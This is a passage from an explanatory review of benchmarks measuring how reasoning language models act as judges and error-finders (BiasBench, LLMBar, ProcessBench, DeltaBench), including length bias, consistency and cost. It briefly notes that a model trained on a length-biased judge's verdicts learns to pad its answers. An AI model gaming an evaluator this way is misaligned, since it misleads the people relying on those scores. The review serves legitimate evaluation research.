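|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Continuation | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Missing text | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| **Total** | **80** | **65** | **52** | **66** | **54** |

R1 trails its partner by 13 items, and QwQ trails its partner by 12. Length, concreteness and continuation account for all of R1's deficit and 9 items of QwQ's. On length, both models did little better than guessing. The newer Qwen3 pairs differ by only 3 and 4 items. If we treat the verdicts of the two models in each pair as independent, chance would produce gaps as large as the older pairs' about once in 40 or 50 tries, and gaps as large as the newer pairs' about half the time. So there is decent evidence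 that R1 and QwQ have this weakness, but very little that reasoning models in general do.

LLMBar, a much larger test, gives the opposite result, with all four reasoning models beating their partners. Its pairs also contain attractive wrong answers, but these fail to do what the user asked, for instance by solving a similar task instead. The scores are consistent with 319 items, which means Qwen3-30B Thinking got 76 more items right than the Instruct version on LLMBar and 3 fewer on BiasBench. The LLMBar result is therefore much stronger evidence for choosing between those two models as a judge.

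Huang and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that reasoning models tend to go through a list of criteria when they judge. A long or detailed answer can score well on many of those criteria, while the same systematic approach exposes an answer that plainly ignores the instruction. This explanation fits the results for length and concreteness, but not for continuation. An answer that continues the user's text has ignored the instruction, so R1 should be good at catching it, yet R1 fell from 10 to 5 on these answers. R1 also did worse than V3 on the part of LLMBar with similar but different tasks, getting 94 of 134 right against V3's 102.

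The bias could also come from R1's later training, since a model that has learned to write polished answers may well favour them too. Even strong judges can have these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including length and concreteness, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that more advanced models weren't always more resistant, and that judges were easier to sway when the two answers were close in quality. A judge may therefore do well on benchmarks with obvious winners and still reward padding when it compares answers from two good models.

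### PlanJudge

R1 can probably judge an answer without being swayed by its length. In *OffsetBias*, fine-tuning on examples designed to counter these biases raised the total score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 51.2% to 85.0%. If a model that small can learn this, a model of R1's size presumably just applies the wrong criteria by default, and a better prompt might be enough to correct it.

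Huang and colleagues tried this with a method called PlanJudge. In the first step, the judge gets or writes a plan that sets out what matters for the task. In the second, it compares the answers by following the plan. The researchers tested plans that they had written for each type of task, plans that the judge wrote itself, and a combination of the two. The BiasBench scores were:

| Judge | No plan | Researchers' plan | Judge's own plan | Combined |
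|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

With the combined plan, R1 rose from 65.00% to 97.50% and QwQ from 67.50% to 95.00%, nearly closing the gap with their partners. RewardBench accuracy also rose slightly for all four models, so the drop in bias didn't come with worse judging elsewhere.

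It is less clear that planning caused the improvement. The second-step prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, which alone could fix some of the length items. The researchers' plans may also reveal part of the answer. Their RewardBench plan for chat questions describes the better response as comprehensive and detailed, and adds that "The inferior response is typically brief". This hints at how that benchmark's answers tend to differ, but it would be bad advice on BiasBench. A plan written the same way for BiasBench would presumably warn the judge about the bias being tested. A fairer test would compare PlanJudge with a single-step prompt containing the same warnings.

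The judges' own plans are better evidence because they contain less outside help, although the prompt for writing them includes a description of the domain. With their own plans, R1 and QwQ each got 13 more items right, V3 got the same number right, and Qwen2.5 got six fewer. R1 with its own plan scored the same as V3 without one. This fits the idea that reasoning models can judge by better criteria if they have to decide on the criteria first.

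PlanJudge also has a drawback that isn't visible in the overall scores. All four models did worse with the combined plan on the 47 LLMBar items in which the wrong answer may be eloquent, and QwQ fell from 42 correct to 35.

### One model with thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about bias. They tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, and showed every pair of answers in both orders. The accuracy figures were:

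| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking raised the average score across the four categories by about 10 points at every model size. However, the smallest model gained little on Chat Hard, the category with subtle or misleading differences. Jayarao and colleagues describe it as worse than random there, but it also failed to give a verdict in the required format on 7% of those items. If those failures were counted as errors, its usable verdicts were right almost exactly half the time, as expected from guessing. Thinking apparently helps only when a model already has some ability at the task.

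Thinking rarely made the 4-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts wrong. On Chat Hard, the model was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and only without it on 4.0%. Thinking also helped in other languages. On a sample of a multilingual version of RewardBench, the average rose from 75.6% to 84.5% with thinking, and most of the improvement was again in the Reasoning and Chat Hard categories.

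Safety was the exception. The largest model scored 95.3% with a rubric (a written list of criteria) and no thinking, against 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. The middle model also did better with a rubric than with thinking, but the smallest did slightly worse. Safety verdicts depend on someone else's policy, which can't be derived by reasoning harder, and these rubrics give the judge a lot of help. The one for dangerous requests states that the correct behaviour is to refuse, so the judge no longer has to work out which kind of response the benchmark favours. Seven worked examples also beat thinking on safety for the 4-billion-parameter model.

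To test for bias, Jayarao and colleagues changed something that shouldn't matter and measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, or added a sentence, such as one claiming that 90% of people prefer one of them. To test for verbosity bias, they had another model lengthen the rejected answer.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
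| Answer order | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Majority opinion | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Named author, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.20% | 93.24% |
| Author's demographic group | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.19% | 93.76% |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.86% | 83.48% |

Averaged across categories, thinking made the model more consistent under every type of change. The only clear exception within a category was the named-author change on Chat Hard, where thinking lowered consistency from 85.7% to 83.7%. Verbosity reduced consistency the most, both with and without thinking. Even with thinking on, lengthening the worse answer changed about one verdict in six.

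### Why both findings can be true

Thinking can make a judge more consistent when an answer is padded, even though R1 and QwQ are easily misled by length. Both findings can be true because one study measured whether padding changes the verdict, and the other measured whether the verdict is correct. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the worse answer is longer in all 80 pairs of a benchmark. Its accuracy is zero. If every worse answer is then made even longer, the judge still picks it every time, so its consistency is 100%. A consistency test detects a bias only when it changes the verdict, so it misses any bias that had already determined the verdict.

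Consistency also tends to rise with accuracy, regardless of how bias changes. A judge that can't tell which answer is better is close to guessing, and two independent guesses agree only half the time, while a judge that can identify the better answer tends to pick it both times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between eight judges' accuracy on LLMBar and how often they changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Thinking made Qwen3-4B far more accurate on Chat Hard and Reasoning, so it would probably have become more consistent there even if its bias toward long answers had stayed the same.

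The kind of question matters too. Jayarao and colleagues limited their verbosity test to questions with verifiable answers. On a maths problem, a thinking judge can work out the answer and reject a wrong one, however long it is. It can't do this when comparing two pieces of advice and deciding whether the extra detail is useful. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models were more robust on factual content but still open to bias.

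The comparisons also isolate different causes. If training had given Qwen3-4B a preference for polish, both modes could share it, and comparing them would not reveal it. The models also differ greatly in size and later training. Testing a single Qwen3 model on BiasBench with thinking on and off would help separate the causes. If thinking lowered the score, the extra reasoning would be the cause; otherwise, training would be the more likely one.

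The BiasBench result is the more worrying of the two for someone who uses a model as a judge. A user can often detect inconsistency by swapping the order of the answers and asking again, but this check doesn't catch a judge that consistently prefers longer answers. A model trained on that judge's verdicts will learn to write longer answers.

### What the gain costs

Jayarao and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-4B uses 1.82 times as much computation when it judges with thinking as when it judges without it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* gives a ratio of 6.25 for the same model. The ratios probably differ mostly because they count different things. The first includes the computation needed to read the question and both answers, which is the same in both modes and makes up most of the total when the judge writes little. The second counts tokens consumed during generation. If we take only the output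 part of Jayarao and colleagues' estimates, thinking uses between 3.6 and 7.3 times as much computation, depending on the category. The 6.25 ratio is a better guide to waiting time, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many at once.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* combines results from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Cost ratio |
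|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04% | 78.35% | 19.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96% | 86.50% | 6.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.20% | 87.86% | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct / R1-trained Llama-8B | 67.32% | 79.93% | 4.12 |

The "without reasoning" judges in this study still wrote a short explanation before their verdict, so the table compares brief reasoning with long reasoning. The gains from long reasoning were largest on maths and code, and were small and sometimes negative on safety and knowledge.

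Two of the study's examples show why. In the first, two answers count the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The ordinary judge chose the more detailed answer, which had miscounted the factors in 49. The reasoning judge did the calculation, got 7 + 1 = 8, and chose correctly. In the second, one answer attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose iron oxide, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

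#### Deciding when to think

The obvious way to save money is to use reasoning only where it helps. The researchers first asked Qwen3 itself whether it needed to reason about each pair. It answered yes more than 99% of the time at all three sizes, so this saved nothing. They then trained a *router*, a small separate network that reads a numerical representation of the question and both answers, and chooses a mode. Let $r$ be 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be its cost. The router $\pi$ has to solve

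$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

where $C$ is the average budget for each verdict. A router trained on one mix of questions may do badly on another. The full method, called RACER, therefore gives more weight to training examples on which the router does badly. Each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{(\bar r - r_i)/\tau}$, where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward and a smaller $\tau$ makes the reweighting stronger. A similar weighting can put more emphasis on expensive examples, to keep the router within budget.

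With the Llama pair, RACER reached 80.41% accuracy at 2.45 times the ordinary judge's cost, while reasoning on every item reached 79.93% at 4.12 times the cost. RACER can beat constant reasoning because reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, but the possible gain is small. In Jayarao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, even a perfect router would have gained at most 4 points over constant thinking in any category. RACER also beat the best rival router by only about 1 point, so most of the benefit comes from routing itself.

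Taking a vote over repeated verdicts given without reasoning is a poor substitute for reasoning, because voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar items with one vote and 48.2% with five.

#### Better judging or more answers

Judges often pick the best of several attempts at a problem, a method called *best-of-N*. With a fixed amount of computation, a user can generate more attempts or judge them more carefully. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares these options with three generators on seven maths, science and coding benchmarks. *Direct* evaluators, which have learned to give a score without writing anything, chose among 64 attempts, while reasoning evaluators chose among 8 to keep the total computation roughly comparable. A single attempt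 with no selection had an average score of 38.2.

| Evaluator | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which writes ordinary reasoning | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| Best direct evaluator, 72 billion parameters | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| R1-trained Qwen-32B, judging each step | 50.3 | – |
| R1-trained Qwen-32B, judging the whole solution | 51.1 | – |
| R1-trained Qwen-32B, both scores combined | 52.0 | – |

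With 8 attempts, the combined reasoning evaluator scored 1.4 points higher than the best direct evaluator did with 64, at less than half the size. It is safer to call this a match than a win, because in a repeat analysis of a reasoning evaluator with 8 attempts, the 96% confidence interval was 47.6 to 55.6, much wider than the lead. The step-by-step evaluator also had help from another model that divided each solution into steps. With the same help, the best direct evaluator scored 49.9 with 8 attempts, 0.4 points lower.

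More attempts can even make the result worse. The researchers describe an evaluator's score for an answer $x$ as

$$E(x) = u(x) + \delta(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the answer's true quality and $\delta(x)$ is the evaluator's error. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest $E$. As the number of attempts grows, so does the chance that one of them has a large positive error and wins without deserving to. One direct evaluator's average fell from 40.2 with 2 attempts to 35.5 with 64, which is worse than not selecting at all. The reasoning evaluators kept improving up to 8 attempts, but the study didn't test them beyond that. The error term also includes systematic biases. If a judge likes long answers, a larger pool gives it more long answers to choose from.

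Which option takes less computation depends on the sizes of the two models. The study estimates computation as parameters multiplied by tokens. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes a 1,000-token answer and a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens about it, judging takes less than a third as much computation as writing the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 32-billion-parameter judge, judging at the same lengths would take nearly 14 times as much computation as writing the answer.

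The advantage extended beyond maths and code, but not to every subject. On multiple-choice questions in economics, engineering and law, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator averaged 58.3% with 8 attempts, while the best direct evaluator averaged 55.1% with 64 attempts. But on law questions answered by Llama-3.1-70B, a direct evaluator scored 51.0% and the reasoning evaluator 47.5%. As with R1 on JudgeBench, reasoning helped less reliably when the answer depended on knowledge.

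### Newer models

Huang and colleagues' four model pairs date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. The two newer pairs had smaller BiasBench gaps than R1 and QwQ did, so the problem may be fading, although differences of 3 and 4 items can't establish a trend. Huang and colleagues left out closed models because it is unclear how their reasoning and non-reasoning versions are related.

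*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* avoids that difficulty by comparing five frontier models with and without thinking mode in May 2026. The models gave verdicts on moral scenarios, so the study measures agreement and consistency instead of accuracy. Overall agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 without thinking to 0.79 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But thinking made three of the five models less likely to change their verdicts when the demographic details of the people involved changed, and made none more likely to. Jayarao and colleagues saw the same kind of improvement in a model with only 4 billion parameters.

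Greater capability doesn't eliminate these biases. In the July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

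## Finding the wrong step

A judge can pick the better of two answers without knowing where the worse one went wrong. Two benchmarks test whether overseers can locate reasoning errors that human experts have marked, and their first results conflict. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored well above every other overseer on ProcessBench (December 2024), but below an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters on DeltaBench (February 2025).

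### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four maths datasets, ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and had twelve ordinary models solve them. Experts with doctoral-level training then marked the first wrong step in each solution. Three experts read each one, and if they disagreed, more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the solutions that still had no such agreement after five readings, about 30% of the total. The discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so the 3,400 that remain may make overseers look a little better than they are.

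ProcessBench's F1 combines an overseer's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low. The table shows both accuracies on Omni-MATH, one of the benchmark's two olympiad-level parts, and the average F1 across all four parts.

| Overseer | First error located | Sound solutions passed | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 | 87.9 |
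| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Best process reward model | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.1% | 92.5% | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 5.1 |

o1-mini leads mostly because it does better on flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct passed about as many sound solutions but located only a third as many first errors. The small Llama model located more errors than Qwen2.5-32B did, but it also wrongly reported errors in 99% of the sound solutions, which brought its F1 close to zero.

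The strong result for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ, depended partly on how it was tested. When Zheng and colleagues gave the open models eight tries at each solution and took a majority vote, it beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 22 points. When each model had a single try and always wrote its most likely next token, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 49.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 45.2, a lead of only 4 points. This way of generating text can send reasoning models into loops, which may account for some of the drop. The finished QwQ-32B later reached 74.5.

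Process reward models did poorly at the time. The best one, which Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels, scored below GPT-4o. The other five had average scores between 26.6 and 42.1. Some of those five were trained on automatic labels that rate a step by how often it leads to a right answer, so the labels miss wrong steps that still lead to one.

### The same test in 2026

ProcessBench is still in use. *GPRM* (2026), a November 2026 paper on process reward models, includes it among its standard tests. The best recent comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning overseers comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, who ran seven models with thinking off and on. They also built a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, on which the overseer again has to find the first error. The F1 scores were:

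| Model | ProcessBench, off → on | Science and logic, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 63.8 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 → 81.0 | 55.4 → 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 76.5 | 36.7 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 → 76.0 | 34.4 → 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 75.7 | 34.5 → 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 → 73.6 | 29.3 → 32.5 |

Thinking improved every model's average on both benchmarks. The small Qwen3 models gained the most in maths, where the 4-billion-parameter version with thinking beat the 32-billion-parameter version without it. They gained much less outside maths, and thinking lowered scores on some kinds of logic problem. Qwen3-4B's score on abductive reasoning (inferring a likely cause) fell from 19.0 to 5.8.

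Process reward models have caught up in maths but not elsewhere. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, ahead of GPT-5.5 without thinking, but only 37.4 on science and logic. Some of the progress has come from more detailed labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check each step separately for mathematical errors and for inconsistencies before scoring it. The model scored 69.5 on ProcessBench.

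None of these models matched o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash are far better at maths. The prompts may differ, but the benchmark is probably also unreliable for ranking the strongest overseers. A strict overseer may object to a real gap that the human experts let pass, and then get no credit for the solution. GPT-5.5 seems prone to this. With thinking off, it flagged a step before the marked error in 41.7% of flawed solutions on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, against 24.3% for Gemini. The human labels are also uncertain at this level. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that made it into ProcessBench.

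### DeltaBench

The solutions in ProcessBench are short and tidy, and none of them came from a reasoning model. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which is built from the long traces of three reasoning models: R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens, with 562 on maths, 373 on programming, and the rest on science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, one per subtask, with an average of about 16 per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked whether each section was correct and whether it was useful.

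The critic has to list every flawed section. He et al. calculated F1 from precision and recall for each trace, then averaged the scores across traces.

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.3% | 28.1% | 27.3 |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0 |
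| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 30.1% | 28.6% | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7% | 28.0% | 24.9 |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 |
| R1-trained Qwen-32B | 17.2% | 18.7% | 16.3 |

He and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage as critics. That is a fair reading of the table, but the table doesn't show that reasoning training made them worse. R1 scored 1 point higher than V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, even though R1 had written some of the traces and was much worse at criticising its own. The clearest loss is in the Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, which scored 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini did much better than GPT-4o, which suggests that the score measures something other than general ability.

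A critic also has to read through redundant reasoning, which made up an average of 27% of each annotated trace. The models often reflected on their earlier work, but about 67.8% of these reflections counted as useless because they didn't lead to the right answer. R1 had the highest share of effective reflections. A check that rightly confirms a sound step may count as useless under this definition, so the figure doesn't show how often reflection goes wrong. It does mean that "let me verify this" in a trace is weak evidence that the model checked its work.

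Most critics did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors, where the model chooses an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. A critic can check a calculation by redoing it, but a bad strategy may contain no false statements. Sun and colleagues got a different result in science and logic. With thinking off, the four ordinary language models they examined missed 36.3% of computational errors and 25.1% of logical ones. The models varied widely, with Kimi-K2 missing 54.7% of the computational errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 missing 18.9%.

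### How a corrected mistake counts

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then fix it, which ordinary models' solutions in ProcessBench do much less. The apple problem can show how the two benchmarks treat this. Suppose a reasoning model writes:

1. 12 × 20 = 240 apples.
2. 15% of 240 is 36, so 240 − 36 = 214 apples are good.
3. 214 × $0.50 = $107.
4. Wait, 214 + 36 is 250, not 240. So 204 apples are good.
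5. 204 × $0.50 = $102.
6. Another way: 85% of 240 is 204, so $102 is right.

Under ProcessBench's rules, the first error is in step 2, even though the trace later corrects it and reaches the right answer. A critic that marks the whole trace as correct because the final answer is right gets no credit.

DeltaBench's scoring is more complicated. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), who copied its rules to test newer models in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that the rules count a section as a target if the annotators marked it as wrong *or* as not useful, and ignore any flags after the last target. The table compares four critics on a hypothetical example in which the annotators marked section 2 as wrong and sections 3 and 6 as not useful. It also includes a version of DeltaBench in which only real errors are targets.

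| Sections flagged | ProcessBench | DeltaBench F1 | DeltaBench F1, errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No credit | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Credit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | Credit | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All six | No credit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The critic that flags only section 2 locates the error best, but it scores lower on DeltaBench than a critic that flags everything. A precise critic can therefore lose points for not flagging work that is correct but unnecessary.

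It isn't obvious how a benchmark should treat repaired errors. In the labelling instructions for *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), as in ProcessBench, a flawed step stays "incorrect" even if later reasoning fixes it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels steps that build on a mistake as wrong ("error propagation") and steps after the model has corrected it as right again ("error cessation"). In the apple trace, section 3 would be wrong and section 5 right. *ExComm* (2026) instead has the critic report both the error and whether the trace recovers from it, which seems the most useful for someone deciding what to do next.

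Repaired errors can still matter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that long failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked. But a critic that doesn't flag a repaired error may still have understood the trace. He et al. don't score repaired and unrepaired errors separately, so we can't tell how much of the reasoning models' low recall comes from leaving repaired errors unflagged.

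### Trace length

Critics get worse as traces get longer. He et al. found that R1 and GPT-4o did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models were steadier, probably because they score one section at a time, but they performed worse overall. The solutions in ProcessBench are far shorter, averaging 264 tokens at grade-school level and about 760 at olympiad level.

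Length is therefore a good explanation for the low scores on DeltaBench but a poor one for the change in ranking, because ordinary critics got worse too. Reading a long trace all at once seems to be part of the difficulty for both kinds of model. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did poorly on DeltaBench when it judged the whole trace at once, and better with a method that checked one claim at a time.

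### First error or every error

DeltaBench penalises critics that find the first error and then stop looking, while ProcessBench does not. Stopping early can't be R1's main problem, though, because it missed the first error in most DeltaBench traces. When He and colleagues measured how often critics found the first flawed section, GPT-4-turbo found it in 57.0% of traces, V3 in 31.7% and R1 in 29.9%.

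These figures come from a different test than ProcessBench's, though. Each is within 1 point of the same model's recall, which suggests that a critic gets credit if the first flawed section appears anywhere in its list. On ProcessBench, an earlier false alarm would cancel that credit. Only 37% of GPT-4-turbo's flags were right on average, so it would probably lose much of its lead under ProcessBench's rule.

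Reasoning models have a modest advantage on other benchmarks that label every step. PRMBench contains 6,216 problems with artificial errors, in solutions much shorter than DeltaBench's traces. In results collected by Pala and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 66.0 and its thinking version 68.8. However, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 63.6, below GPT-4o's 66.8, although it beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, reports that thinking models clearly beat ordinary ones of the same size. But GPT-5.2's chat version did much better than its thinking version on tasks with several turns of conversation.

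Listing every error can also turn one bad judgment into many. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44.48% of an error-detection tool's false alarms were propagated errors. In some traces, the tool wrongly rejected an early statement and then rejected a long series of steps that depended on it. ProcessBench would count this as one mistake.

### How readily a critic objects

DeltaBench rewards critics that flag a lot, and this explains more of the ranking than length or the number of errors to find. The 17 critics rank in almost the same order by F1 as by recall. The main exception is R1, which came tenth on recall but seventh on F1 because it had the fourth-best precision.

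Almost all the traces in DeltaBench contain errors, because He and colleagues chose ones that were likely to. A critic that objects to everything therefore loses some precision but has few correct solutions to wrongly reject. That is why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could score 5.1 on ProcessBench and still beat o1-mini on DeltaBench.

Changing the cut-off for flagging errors can greatly change a process reward model's results. He et al. first flagged sections that scored more than one standard deviation below the average, which gave Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a recall of 30.3% and an F1 of 29.2. With a different cut-off, its recall rose to 73.9% and its F1 to 46.5, well above GPT-4-turbo's 40.8. He et al. consider the second result inflated, because that cut-off forces the model to flag a fixed share of the sections. The model's score for each section was the same in both cases, so its ability to tell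 good sections from bad had not improved.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it read each DeltaBench trace three times. The best single reading had an F1 of 39.7, a majority vote gave 38.7, and combining all the flags gave 48.2. The model evidently flags different problems on each reading, so a single reading understates what it can find.

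This doesn't explain why the reasoning models of 2024 flagged so little on DeltaBench. On ProcessBench, o1-mini located most errors in flawed solutions, so it didn't generally leave errors unflagged.

### Critics that lose sight of the task

He and colleagues examined how the weaker critics failed and found two problems that were common among reasoning models. The first was failing to follow instructions. The models trained on R1's outputs tended to answer the original question instead of criticising the trace. R1 and o1-preview also had trouble with the instructions, while GPT-4o had no failures of this kind. The second problem was overconfidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-preview often assumed that a trace was correct without examining it properly.

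Both problems fit what reasoning training rewards. A model trained to solve problems is given a problem and thousands of words of familiar-looking reasoning, but is told to do something other than solve it. The R1-trained models probably suffered most because they had learned to imitate R1's solutions. This confusion is less harmful on ProcessBench, where the critic reads a short solution and ends with a single number, much like the answer to a maths problem.

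If the instructions are the difficulty, better prompts should help, and newer models should need them less. Wang and colleagues tested this on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of solutions to recent competition problems. They compared a simple prompt with one that asked for much more detail, including the severity of each error and evidence for it. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the simple prompt and 83.9 with the other, so the wording made little difference for this model. Nobody has published the same comparison for R1 or o1-mini on DeltaBench, where it would be more informative.

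The benchmarks probably conflict for several reasons. Early reasoning models could check short solutions well but sometimes lost track of the task on long traces, and DeltaBench's scoring then favoured critics that objected more often. In the comparison between V3 and R1, the best-matched pair in the study, the advantage of reasoning disappeared on long traces but did not reverse.

### Newer reasoning models on long traces

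Wang and colleagues ran newer models on 1,226 of DeltaBench's traces, all with high reasoning effort:

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, in the original study | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three readings | 46.9% | 40.0% | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 42.8% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6% | 42.9% | 47.2 |

The best reasoning models now beat GPT-4-turbo, but by surprisingly little given how much more capable they are. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the prompt, which differed from the original.

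The limit may come partly from the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also calculated *balanced accuracy*, the average of a critic's accuracy on flawed sections and its accuracy on sound ones. Guessing would score 50%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8% on DeltaBench and 83.9% on Hard2Verify. Both tests require the critic to find every error, and Hard2Verify's solutions are fairly long, averaging about 2,000 tokens. But they are solutions rather than raw thinking full of detours, and their labels mark only errors. Since GPT-5.4 can find errors in long and difficult mathematics, its low score on DeltaBench must come from the greater length, the detours, the labels or some combination.

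These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Wang and colleagues didn't test any model both with and without it. A better test would run the Qwen3 models on DeltaBench with thinking off and on, count only real errors as targets, and include traces without errors. For now, the best evidence that thinking helps comes from short solutions.

The wrong step is also difficult to find in traces of AI agents, which include actions as well as reasoning. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether a model can name the step that caused an agent to fail. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half. The best method that didn't use a language model was right in 21.1%.

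Imperfect error location can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had a panel of four open reasoning models check 1,920 solutions that Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super wrote for problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The panel flagged an error in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers. It also flagged 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, and nobody has checked how many of those contained a real mistake. Nemotron then tried the flagged problems again. Its accuracy on them rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when it was given only the locations of the flagged steps, and to 76.2% when it was also given the panel's explanations and severity ratings. The study did not test retries without feedback, so some of the first gain may come from having another attempt. The further 5 points come from what the panel wrote about the errors, which in some cases included the correct value.

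## Leniency and false alarms

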